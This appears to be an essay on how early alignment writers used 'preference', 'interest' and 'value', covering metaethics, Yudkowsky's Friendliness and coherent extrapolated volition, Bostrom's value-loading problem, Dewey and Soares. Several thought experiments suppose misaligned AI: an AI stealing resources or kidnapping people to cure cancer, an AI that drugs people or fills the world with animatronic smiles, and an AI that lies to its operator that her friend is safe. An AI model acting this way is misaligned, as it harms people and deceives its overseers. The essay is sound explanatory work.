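# "Preferences", "values" and "Value": how early writers on AI alignment chose their words

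## What "preference", "interest", "value" and "moral realism" mean

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to pursue. The technical problem is how to make a system reliably serve a given aim, and the normative problem is what that aim should be.

A system's alignment target is whatever the system is meant to serve. Since 2001, writers on AI alignment have variously called that target our volition, value, human values, human preferences, intentions and interests. The words sound nearly interchangeable, and authors have often used them that way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) remarked that "value" can serve as a placeholder for many things, and in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) called terms like "human values" notoriously imprecise.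 Philosophers and economists had drawn most of the distinctions the subject needs before anyone applied them to machines.

### What a person wants, what is good for her, and what is right

Suppose a woman finds a wallet on a train, containing $300 and the owner's address. She wants to take the money to a casino that evening. Spending it at the dentist would do her more good, since she has put off a root canal for a year. But she ought to send the wallet back with the money in it.

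Wanting, preferring and valuing are all attitudes, or states of a person's mind. A person can want a single thing, but preferring involves comparing two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", and separates it from the claim that X is better than Y in some impersonal sense. Valuing usually suggests a steadier attitude that the person endorses. For example, a smoker who wishes the craving would go away wants cigarettes but doesn't value them.

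The dentist serves her interest, which is what is good for a person whether or not she wants it. Gabriel lists several reasons people's preferences can differ from their interests: they do not know what their choices will do to them, they are addicted, they discount the future too heavily, or they want to hurt themselves. He takes a less obvious reason from the economist Amartya Sen, which is that people who have had few opportunities learn to want less. A servant who was never offered any schooling may sincerely prefer to do without it, but her preference is poor evidence that schooling would do her no good.

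Not every philosopher separates preference from interest. Some equate a person's welfare with her material conditions and some with a mental state such as happiness, but others equate it with getting what she prefers. Misinformed and self-defeating preferences are a persistent problem for that last theory. Its defenders reply by counting only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she were rational and knew the relevant facts. The woman with the wallet would probably choose the dentist if she thought calmly about the odds and her tooth. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no easy way to work out a person's informed preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances. Gabriel adds David Hume's point that someone can be fully informed and think clearly yet have any ultimate aim, including a cruel one.

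Sen also pointed out that people have preferences about much more than their own lives. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger prefers to give it, but not because the operation is good for her. If "preference" covers everything that moves people to choose, then satisfying people's preferences cannot be the same as making them better off.

Neither preferences nor interests determine what is right. Gabriel observes that stealing may be in my interest, but I am still not entitled to steal. A society might avert a riot by punishing an innocent person. This would benefit nearly everyone, but it would still be wrong. An AI system that served only its user's interests would help her keep someone else's wallet if that benefited her.

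### Two senses of "value"

In ordinary speech, a person's values are the things, such as honesty or loyalty, that she considers good or right and uses to settle moral questions. Philosophers also use "value" for what really is good, regardless of who recognizes it. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) describe value as what ought to be promoted in the world, and their examples include autonomy, justice, care and well-being.

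Economists and AI researchers often use "value", or "utility", to mean a number that represents how desirable an outcome is to some agent. Used this way, the word implies no moral commitment. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward signal defines the program's goal, and a value function estimates how much reward the program can expect in the long run from each situation. A chess program of this kind might assign a value of 0.93 to a position in which it is a rook ahead.

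A third use of "value" refers to price. It is close to the technical use, and Gabriel warns against confusing it with the moral sense, because markets misprice or fail to price goods such as friendship, justice and the natural environment.

Phrases like "value alignment" are ambiguous. An engineer may take the term to mean matching one mathematical function to another, while a moral philosopher may take it to mean sharing commitments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote of "value alignment" for some years, eventually explained the difference to his readers.

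### From a ranking to a number

The technical sense rests on a simple construction. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of slides on utility theory, uses three drinks as its example, with coffee ranked over orange juice and orange juice over tea. Two conditions let us turn such a ranking into numbers. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two drinks the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive: if she likes coffee at least as much as juice, and juice at least as much as tea, then she likes coffee at least as much as tea. Given both, we can choose a utility function *u* such that

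*u*(A) > *u*(B) if and only if she prefers A to B.

Many functions will do:

| | Coffee | Orange juice | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Another, equally good | 100 | 2 | −5 |

Economists call such a representation ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters. The second row does not mean that she likes coffee fifty times as much as juice.

To give the gaps a meaning, theorists bring in gambles, an approach that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Set coffee at 1 and tea at 0. Now offer the woman a choice between juice for certain and a lottery that yields coffee with probability *p* and tea otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, then

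*u*(juice) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8,

and juice lies four fifths of the way from tea to coffee. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action with the highest average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability.

Real preferences can violate both transitivity and completeness. If someone prefers coffee to juice, juice to tea and tea to coffee, no numbers fit her ranking, because *u*(coffee) would have to be greater than itself. A trader could also exploit her. Starting with tea, she would pay ten cents to swap it for juice, ten more to swap that for coffee, and ten more to get her tea back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates incompleteness with a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A person may be unable to say which she prefers,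 and she need not be indifferent between them.

This construction starts with preferences and derives the numbers from them. Earlier economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure that explained why people preferred one thing to another, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that, with no accurate way to measure it, social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to go further and define preferences by choices, with no mention of mental states. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses rather than from what she says. This inference can be wrong because choices also depend on beliefs. For example, a customer who orders tea because she thinks the coffee machine is broken may still prefer coffee.

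The mathematics doesn't test whether a ranking is decent. A man who would most like to see his neighbour ruined, and would rather see him getting by than thriving, receives the same 3, 2 and 1 as the coffee drinker. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that expected utility theory gives no standard for which preferences are acceptable. Logicians also use the same symbols and rules for "is better than" in an objective sense as for "she prefers". Replacing "she prefers coffee to tea" with "coffee is better for her than tea", or with a statement about what is morally better, would leave the function unchanged. So when a paper on AI contains a utility function, the function alone does not show whether the author means somebody's wants, her welfare or the moral truth.

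### Moral realism and its rivals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, so all of humanity could be mistaken about right and wrong. Dancy (2011) writes in *Moral realism* that agreeing that an act is right does not make it right, just as agreeing that a bomb is safe does not make it safe.

Anti-realists reject moral realism for different reasons. Noncognitivists hold that moral sentences are not attempts to state truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this with A. J. Ayer's view that "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that moral claims are attempts to state truths but never succeed, much as an atheist thinks of claims about what God commands.

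A view between these and realism holds that there are moral truths, but that they depend on us. The same entry uses a diamond as an example. A diamond consists of carbon whatever people think. It is also a fact that the diamond is worth $1,000, and a careless buyer can get this wrong, but it is worth that much only because of how people regard diamonds. On the middle view, goodness is like the price, except that it depends on the attitudes people would have after proper reflection. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, the philosopher David Lewis (2009) defined a value as something that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then asked which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

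This view is attractive because it allows a slaveholder to be wrong by the standard of what he would endorse if he knew and thought more, without positing moral facts independent of human minds. But Lewis's questions are hard to answer. Joe Carlsmith, whose best guess had been a view of this kind, examined three problems with it in *On the limits of idealized values*. The first is circularity, since choosing the ideal conditions already seems to take some values. The second is indeterminacy, since different choices could lead the same person to different conclusions. The third is "passivity", since someone who waits to discover what an idealized self would want may be avoiding a decision that is hers to make. Carlsmith concluded that, without strong empirical assumptions, the view is ill-suited to supply the authoritative standard that some people want from it.

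Philosophers disagree about whether the middle view counts as realism. *Moral Anti-Realism* classes it as anti-realist because it makes moral facts non-objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), a realist need only believe that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. The entry also records a dispute over constructivism, the family of theories that includes the middle view. Some self-described realists welcome certain versions of constructivism, while others object that making the facts depend on us changes the subject. The middle view is not realism by the stricter definition above, but the looser usage is common enough that calling an author a realist means little unless the reader knows which definition is meant.

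Moral relativism is separate from moral realism, because a person can believe that different duties bind different groups and that this is an objective fact.

### "Align AI with human values", read in different ways

For a realist, human values are people's beliefs about what is good, and they may be false. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes alignment on this view as a problem of estimating moral facts, with human behaviour as evidence. The paper doubts that this helps much, because realist theories disagree radically about what the facts are, and realism provides no method for getting from data on what people do to what they ought to do. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths to theorems, which are the same whether a human or a machine proves them. If morality is like that, an AI that was a genuine moral agent could find the moral truths for itself. It would then depart from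 its designers' list of values where the list was wrong, even if they objected.

On the middle view, the phrase refers to what people would value after reflection. The task is then to encode the right procedure rather than the content, as *The Specification Trap* puts it when describing constructivism. Writers on alignment call this kind of procedure extrapolation, which means working out how a person's wants would change with more knowledge, reflection and self-control.

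If noncognitivists or error theorists are right, there are no moral facts for an AI to track, but it can still conform to people's moral attitudes. Gabriel gives practical reasons for it to do so. Shared ideals help communities solve collective-action problems and keep relationships stable, and conforming to them would rule out many malicious uses. He also thinks the metaethical dispute has limited significance for alignment, because in practice designers can align AI only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly describes present "AI ethics" as a reflection of the moral principles of a system's human creators.

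This seems right as an account of what engineers can do, but the dispute still matters for deciding what would count as failure. Suppose an AI adopts the moral beliefs of a society that approves of slavery. A realist can say that the system is wrong about ethics. On the middle view, whether it is wrong depends on whether the society would still approve of slavery after reflection. An error theorist will say that neither the society nor its critics have stated a moral truth, though he or she may detest slavery as much as anyone.

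Writers with any of these views can use the word "values", and "preferences" is no better guide to their metaethics. A utilitarian may believe it is an objective moral truth that only the satisfaction of preferences is good in itself, and would then want AI to serve preferences *because* of moral realism. A noncognitivist may write "human values" and mean only human attitudes. "Interests" sounds the most objective of the three, but someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied wishes will define interests in terms of preferences, and an error theorist about morality can still believe that vitamin C is good for people. An author's reasons for choosing a word are therefore better evidence of their metaethics than the word itself.

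## 2001 to 2011: Yudkowsky moves from "Friendliness" to "volition" to "value"

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, discussed machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot intervene once they start. He warned that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Later authors on alignment, including Stuart Russell, have quoted this warning.

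Wiener took one illustration from W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener thought that real machines could carry out instructions just as literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, and a machine trained on a badly scored war game might win by the game's scoring while its country was destroyed.

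He moved freely between "purpose", "desire", "wish" and "interest" and defined none of them. "Really desire" is also ambiguous. The father did desire £200, but he may have failed to mention that he also wanted a living son. Or what he really desired may be what he would have wished for if he had known what would follow. The first reading requires a fuller list of what a person wants now, while the second requires guessing what that person would want if better informed. Some forty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this problem at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he changed his vocabulary as he worked on it from 2001 to 2011.

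### "Friendliness"

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called the target "Friendliness", with a capital letter. His glossary describes it as the actions, behaviours and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent. He chose "Friendly AI" to avoid implying a particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Any design would qualify if people would call its behaviour friendly. He sometimes summarized the aim for people as eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he did not intend that summary to be programmed into an AI.

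Friendly behaviour depends on facts as well as aims. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct cars there, whatever either party had demanded. He also wanted the machine to treat its own goals as hypotheses about Friendliness that might be wrong. If a programmer typed "You have been Fierndly", the machine should recognize the typo, and it should be equally ready to find that its programmers had made a moral mistake.

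For Yudkowsky, the hypotheses were about human psychology, minus the programmers' peculiarities. He divided a person into adaptations that practically all healthy humans share, traits that vary in strength along a bell curve, and personal beliefs, and said the AI should base its morality on the first two. When the AI superimposed everyone's preferences, selfish ones would largely cancel out, because each selfish person favours somebody different, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. If 95% of humanity agreed that equal shares were fair, the 5% who each claimed the whole solar system would not change the result. He called the outcome "programmer-independent normative altruism".

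The term "Friendliness" did not commit Yudkowsky to accepting or rejecting moral realism. He described an objective morality as one that could be proved without any moral premise, "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", and said he would take it if he could get it. But his design for the AI did not depend on there being one. The AI would correct itself by using its philosophy as a whole to judge each part, much as a human philosopher does.

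### How a volition differs from a decision

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) kept "Friendliness" as the name of the objective but gave a new account of what it should contain. The 2001 document had used "volitional Friendliness" for an interim policy. The 2004 essay made volition central and introduced it with a small example.

A man named Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky therefore says that Fred's volition is to have box B, and that someone who hands him box A has granted his request without helping him.

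In this example, a volition is much the same as an informed preference. An economist could say that Fred prefers diamonds to empty boxes and is mistaken about the boxes, like the customer who orders tea because she thinks the coffee machine is broken. But correcting a fact is only the simplest kind of extrapolation. The essay defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish if we "knew more" and could think faster, if our characters were closer to the ones we would like to have, and if we had done more of our growing up together.

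Each condition adds something to a present wish. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might, by thinking faster, see that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. Growing up together accounts for how people influence one another, since a person who had spent years deciding everything alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what humanity wants.

The condition about the people we wish we were goes furthest beyond informed preference. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. A machine that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has invented this reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. The machine has to use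 Fred's wishes about his own character to decide which of his other wishes count, because learning more about Steve would not settle this case.

The essay names three ways that extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. "Spread" is unpredictability, and "muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Yudkowsky thought that only short distances are legitimate between friends, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision.

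The AI would then combine billions of these volitions. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, because a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it may be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. In an email from June 2004, he was still calling the idea "collective volition". In a note quoted in LessWrong's entry on the proposal, he explained that the AI should act only on the parts that cohere and otherwise keep options open, so "coherent" does not mean that he expected everyone's wishes to agree.

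Yudkowsky denied that the proposal's output would have any moral authority, so the proposal was not a definition of goodness. He wrote that he would decline to help people get some things even if their volitions coherently favoured those things. He described the plan as an attempt "not to be a jerk", and as a first step that humanity's volition could replace with something else. He said that, to decide what is right, he could only take the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, "and call it the right answer". That answer depends on his own extrapolated volition, so he could consistently believe that everyone else's had gone wrong.

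### The case against a list of principles

Other people who thought about machine morality tended to propose a few rules. Yudkowsky called these the "Four Great Moral Principles" or the "Ten Commandments" and had several objections to them.

A permanent list of principles would preserve any mistakes in it. People once regarded slavery as normal, and something we do every day may appall our descendants as much as slavery appalls us. Programmers also have no special right to decide for everyone else. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda members building a superintelligence and asked what advice he would want them to follow. Neither side would want the other to program in its own principles, but each could accept the other's advice to extrapolate volition and to include the whole world.

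He also thought that lists depend on a human audience. A person who hears "protect people from harm" interprets it using emotions that the speaker shares and never thinks to mention, but a machine built from scratch would lack those emotions.

Even a machine that understood every item would ignore whatever the list left out. Yudkowsky put this in terms of a utility function, while noting that human psychology does not really run on one. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of 245 components:

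*U*(x) = *U*₁(x) + *U*₂(x) + … + *U*₂₄₅(x).

Ten commandments would at best give the machine *V*₁ to *V*₁₀, rough copies of *U*₁ to *U*₁₀, and it would go wrong wherever a copy differed from the original. The larger problem is that *U*₁₁ to *U*₂₄₅ would have no weight, so the machine would sacrifice any amount of them for the slightest gain in *V*₁ to *V*₁₀. For example, if the list includes safety but not liberty, the machine will lock people up to keep them safe.

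A questioner named Christian Rovner objected that extrapolation puts everything to a vote, including rights that no majority should be able to remove. Yudkowsky conceded that if only 20% of people turned out to care about fairness, the other 80% might vote to disenfranchise them, or to let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds. But he saw no way to rule this out in advance without taking over the world himself, and he guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His remaining safeguard was a "Last Judge", who might look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the machine off.

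This is a good argument against trusting programmers, but extrapolation still depends on them. They choose whose minds to include and what "knew more" means, and different choices might lead to different futures. Yudkowsky admitted that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". Carlsmith's later worry about circularity applies here.

### One-place and two-place words

In the summer of 2008 Yudkowsky turned from what an AI should do to what "right" means, in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He prepared the ground with a joke about old magazine covers. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008), an artist, also called Fred, draws a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Fred assumes that the monster will find her attractive because she *is* attractive. He has overlooked the fact that attractiveness depends on an admirer as well as on the person admired. It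 is a function with two inputs, or a two-place word:

sexiness(admirer, entity) = a number.

Another way to clear up the confusion is to specify Fred's taste in full, in terms of curves, skin texture and so on. This gives a function with only one input, which the post calls Sexiness_20934. The woman scores 5 on this function. On the monster's function, Sexiness_72546, she scores 0.01 and a slime mould scores 3. Fred and the monster can agree on all of these numbers and differ only in which function they use to choose whom to pursue.

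Programmers call the step from two inputs to one "currying". If we give the function *plus*(a, b) only the number 2, we get a new function that adds 2 to anything. Similarly, if we give "sexiness" only Fred, we get a fixed standard that we can apply without mentioning him again.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, applied this to morality. He treated "right" as a one-place word, rather than a two-place word for which an act is right *for* someone if it fits that person's way of choosing. When he calls an act right, he is applying a particular function that depends on whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice was done, and much more. The function also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them. It is too large to write down and he does not know all of it, so he can be mistaken about what is right, and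 his present values only approximate it.

This is why "right" does not mean "whatever I want". Suppose someone slips Yudkowsky a pill that makes him want to kill people. On the two-place reading with himself as the input, killing becomes right as soon as the pill takes effect, but on the one-place reading it is still wrong. He might kill someone, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

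The pill is a thought experiment, but it illustrates a practical danger for anyone designing an AI. Yudkowsky had noticed in 2001 that a machine with the goal of satisfying people as much as possible could achieve it by altering their brains. If "right" refers to whatever people want at a given moment, the machine does equally well by changing their wants or by meeting them.

### Why no argument moves every mind

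A fixed standard of right and wrong does not guarantee that everyone will care about it. *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, another of the 2008 posts, asks why people find it so terrifying that some possible minds might never agree with us, even in principle. *The Meaning of Right* gives the example of a machine that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe. It may understand that an act would kill a child, but this does not motivate it because it has no bearing on paperclips. An argument works by engaging something already in the listener, and the range of possible minds is so wide that no such thing is present in all of them. Yudkowsky wrote that you cannot argue morality into a rock, but in 2001 he had hoped that an objective morality might do exactly that.

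Some readers took this as a refutation of moral realism. A later LessWrong post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, points out that the same holds for mathematics and science. For any proof, there is some possible mind that will reject it because it doesn't accept the rules of logic, yet nobody concludes that arithmetic is a matter of opinion. The claim therefore counts only against the kind of moral realism that says moral truths would motivate any sufficiently intelligent being.

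### Realism, relativism or neither

Yudkowsky had once held a view of that kind. He wrote in 2004 that a philosophical blunder at sixteen had convinced him he only needed to build a powerful self-improving mind and let it go. By 2008 he had decided that there was "no foundation but humanity" and that people would have no reason to obey even a great light in the sky that commanded them to kill babies.

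His new position fit strict realism in one respect but arguably not in another. The function's outputs do not vary with what anyone thinks or wants, as strict realism requires, so killing would still be wrong if everyone on Earth took the pill. But human minds determine which function the word "right" refers to, and many realists would say that this makes morality depend on us. He was plainly a realist by the looser definition, because he thought that some moral claims are true.

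Yudkowsky's view is closest to the middle position between realism and its rivals. A commenter under the post suggested this, reasoning that if morality includes every argument that would sway us to act, then it is what we would want if we had thought everything through. But Yudkowsky fixes the standard by our minds as they are now. If the pill changed what people would want even after reflection, goodness would change under the simple version of the middle position, but not under his view.

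Other readers objected that this was ordinary relativism. Yudkowsky had invented aliens, the Pebblesorters, who care only about arranging pebbles into heaps of certain sizes. These readers argued that humans and Pebblesorters have different functions, that no argument could convert either side, and that ours seems special only because we use it.

He answered that relativism depends on the two-place reading. A relativist says one thing is right for humans and another is right for Pebblesorters, but Yudkowsky says the Pebblesorters have no views about what is right, because they are asking about something else. *The Meaning of Right* makes the same point with three people who find a pie. If one of them is a psychopath who demands all of it, the fair division is still a third each, not whatever all three can accept, and the psychopath is not interested in fairness.

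This answers anyone who thinks that approving of an act makes it right, but the objection survives in another form, because what "right" refers to still depends on who is speaking. That matters little when the other party is an alien. But if two humans had different functions, each could be correct in their own sense, and their moral argument would be a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky expected this to be rare, because humans share most of their psychology, and he doubted that any present disagreement between healthy people was beyond resolution. He had relied on the same expectation in 2001, when he superimposed everyone's preferences, and in 2004, when he hoped that their volitions would cohere. Whether the expectation is true is an empirical question that no definition of "right" can settle.

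### Complexity, fragility and the singular "value"

The 245 components of 2004 were an early version of what Yudkowsky came to call the complexity of value, the idea that humans care about many things and that no simple principle generates them all. In *The Meaning of Right*, he wrote of "the thousand shards of desire" that natural selection left in us. If any one of them is made the sole criterion, we can imagine a case in which another overrides it. For example, he judged that it would be wrong to pull a child off the railway tracks if that made everyone on Earth unable to love. He thought there was no deeper single criterion behind the parts, though people tend to infer one.

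In a 2009 post, "Value is Fragile", now part of the collection *Value Theory*, Yudkowsky also argued that a future built on nearly all of human value, with one piece missing, could be worth almost nothing. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with all our values except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. In 2011 he put the conclusion into the title of a conference paper, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail.

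Values can be complex without being fragile. If the components add up, a machine that has 244 of them right may still produce a fairly good world, unless the missing one can become disastrously bad. In the boredom example, however, leaving out one component makes the others worth less, because happiness and beauty lose most of their worth to us on the millionth identical repetition. The argument also assumes, as Wiener's warning did, a powerful machine that pursues its goal to the limit and that nobody can correct. People who could still intervene would presumably notice the repetition and object.

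"Value" suits these claims better than "preferences" does. A preference is a particular person's ranking of one thing above another, and the pill can change that ranking, whereas "value" can name the fixed standard. The singular also helps, because a list of preferences sounds like something one could shorten, while fragility implies that the parts are worth little unless they are all present. And it is natural to say that someone has not yet discovered everything she values, but odd to say that she prefers something because of an argument she has never heard.

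Still, the word "value" was not essential, because a writer could define "preferences" as what present-day people would want after hearing every argument, and the pill would not change those either. Yudkowsky did not announce the change. He gave reasons for "Friendly" in 2001 and carefully introduced "volition" in 2004, but he began using "value" in the course of other arguments. In the 2001 glossary, "desirability" flows backward from a goal to the actions that lead to it. In *The Meaning of Right*, "value flows backward along arrows of causality", from the rescued child to the switch that stops the train and the button that works the switch. This is the planning engineer's sense of "value", which the post uses to explain the moral sense. The word is in lower case there, and a formal definition came only with a later MIRI-related glossary.

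## 2011 to 2017: "value" becomes a placeholder for what the outcome should be

Yudkowsky's 2011 paper on complex value systems appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. The same volume contained Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value", which used "value" in the engineers' sense.

Dewey worried that a very intelligent reinforcement learning agent, which pursues only its reward, would often work at cross-purposes to people, who have other goals. He proposed "value learners" instead. A value learner does not know its own utility function at the start. Its designers tell it what counts as evidence about the function, and it tries to maximize whatever the evidence points to. In simplified form, it scores an action by averaging over the candidate functions:

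score = P(*U*₁) × *U*₁ + P(*U*₂) × *U*₂ + …

Each P is the probability of a candidate given the evidence so far, and each *U* is that candidate's rating of the action's outcome. Suppose a hospital robot assigns 90% probability to a candidate that counts patients who recover and 10% to one that counts empty beds. Treating ten patients, of whom eight recover in their beds, scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. Sending all ten home, where only two recover, scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, so the robot treats them.

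"Value" here refers to the AI's final goal, and the definition doesn't require that goal to be a human one. If the designers chose the evidence badly, the robot could become certain that it should empty the beds. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, later described a similar design that works equally well for any set of values. Someone writes the values down, seals them in an envelope and builds an AI whose goal is to realize whatever the envelope contains.

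### Loading a value into a machine

Bostrom used the term "value-loading problem" by 2012, in a note that referred readers to Dewey and Yudkowsky. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the phrase widely known, and Yudkowsky used it as a title in *The value loading problem* (2015). In the book, Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote some "human value", such as happiness. Justice, freedom, glory or ecological balance would raise similar issues. The programmer needs a utility function that rates possible worlds by how much happiness they contain. But no programming language has a built-in term for happiness, and defining it as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" only adds more words to define. The definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

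In this passage the value is what the programmer cares about, and the machine's counterpart is a utility function. Elsewhere the machine itself has values, as in the abstract of Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), which describes the challenge as endowing an AI with values that would cause it to act in beneficial ways. The word "loading" makes it seem natural to use "values" for both, because loading something moves it without changing it. But if the loading goes wrong, the AI's values differ from the programmer's even though the same word is used for both.

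Readers of the book noticed that the phrase could cover several tasks. In the comments on *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group, one participant distinguished three tasks: working out what we want, writing it down formally, and making it the AI's motivation. Another replied that only the third was the value-loading problem. A third thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in the first two tasks. Some methods Bostrom considered would combine the tasks. For example, an AI might acquire values from experience, somewhat as children do, or begin with temporary goals that its makers replace once it can understand better ones.

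The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that there was much of a problem. *Superintelligence 20* quotes him arguing that an AI skilled enough to manipulate people would need to understand their morality, and that it is hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would then be difficult. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis preferred the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, to whatever a superintelligence might discover. A superintelligence might conclude that humans deserved extermination, and he thought we could object "however wise this decision".

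### Extrapolated volition or moral rightness

Bostrom took seriously the option that Davis feared, in which an AI would find out which actions are objectively right and do those. He called this "moral rightness". It was an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which would have the AI find out what people would want after reflection.

The choice between them depends partly on moral realism. *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015) summarizes the chapter as saying that a moral-rightness AI would do nothing if realism were false, though its builders could tell it to check whether realism is true and fall back on something else if not. If realism is true, moral rightness is the better choice, but it "may be terrible for us".

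Bostrom's example assumes that the correct morality is a hedonistic utilitarianism, on which an act is right only if no available alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so we would all die. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and converting the other hundred billion or so galaxies into hedonium. He was inclined to prefer this outcome. He conceded that it would not give morality absolute priority, but he thought it was consistent with giving morality great weight.

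Häggström disagreed in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argued that the two plans differ only in what happens inside the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant. Within the preserve, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that choice is far worse than every crime in human history. Bostrom had noted that the loss is a tiny fraction of the whole, but Häggström compared this to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. He nevertheless shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

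I find this disagreement useful mainly because it separates the senses of "value". On the assumed theory, creating hedonium would be right, but it would be bad for every living person and almost nobody would want it. An instruction to "give the AI good values" does not specify which of these matters. KatjaGrace doubted that anyone needed to settle this in advance, because if people care about objective morality, an AI that extrapolates their wishes will look into it anyway. That reassures someone who wants to give people what they would want on reflection, but a moral realist may still worry that people would not care enough, and that the AI would then ignore a moral truth because its creators did.

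### From intentions to preferences to interests

In January 2015 MIRI released *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), the last of six technical reports on its research agenda (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). It begins with a superintelligence tasked with curing cancer. The machine might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Its operators presumably intended neither, but a machine can understand an intention without adopting it. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. This is also a reply to Davis, since it separates knowing a morality from being motivated by it.

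The report's abstract refers first to human intentions, then to "what to value", and then to the operators' preferences, while the closing discussion concerns the interests of humanity. Soares did not define these terms or point out that he was switching between them, but each suits a different part of the problem.

"Value" is the main term where the machine learns from labelled examples. In 2001, Bill Hibbard had proposed training a system to recognize happy faces and voices, then having an AI produce as many as it could. Soares objected that the AI would build huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures. The goal depends only on the number of happy-looking, human-shaped things, so a maximizer will sacrifice their size and moral worth for a higher count. If animatronics were forbidden, the AI would use the next-best method, such as drugging people. Training on labelled examples could fail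 in the same way, because people might not think to include a smiling robot labelled "worthless".

Soares turned to "preferences" when he considered a machine that models its operator to work out what she wants. Suppose her friend has to go into hiding. The machine could take him to safety, or it could abandon him somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving her life and tell her he is safe. If she believes it, she may like what she sees in the second case better, but she would not prefer that outcome if she knew what had happened. Her preferences concern the world and not just her experience of it, so a machine cannot learn them only by predicting what she would like to observe.

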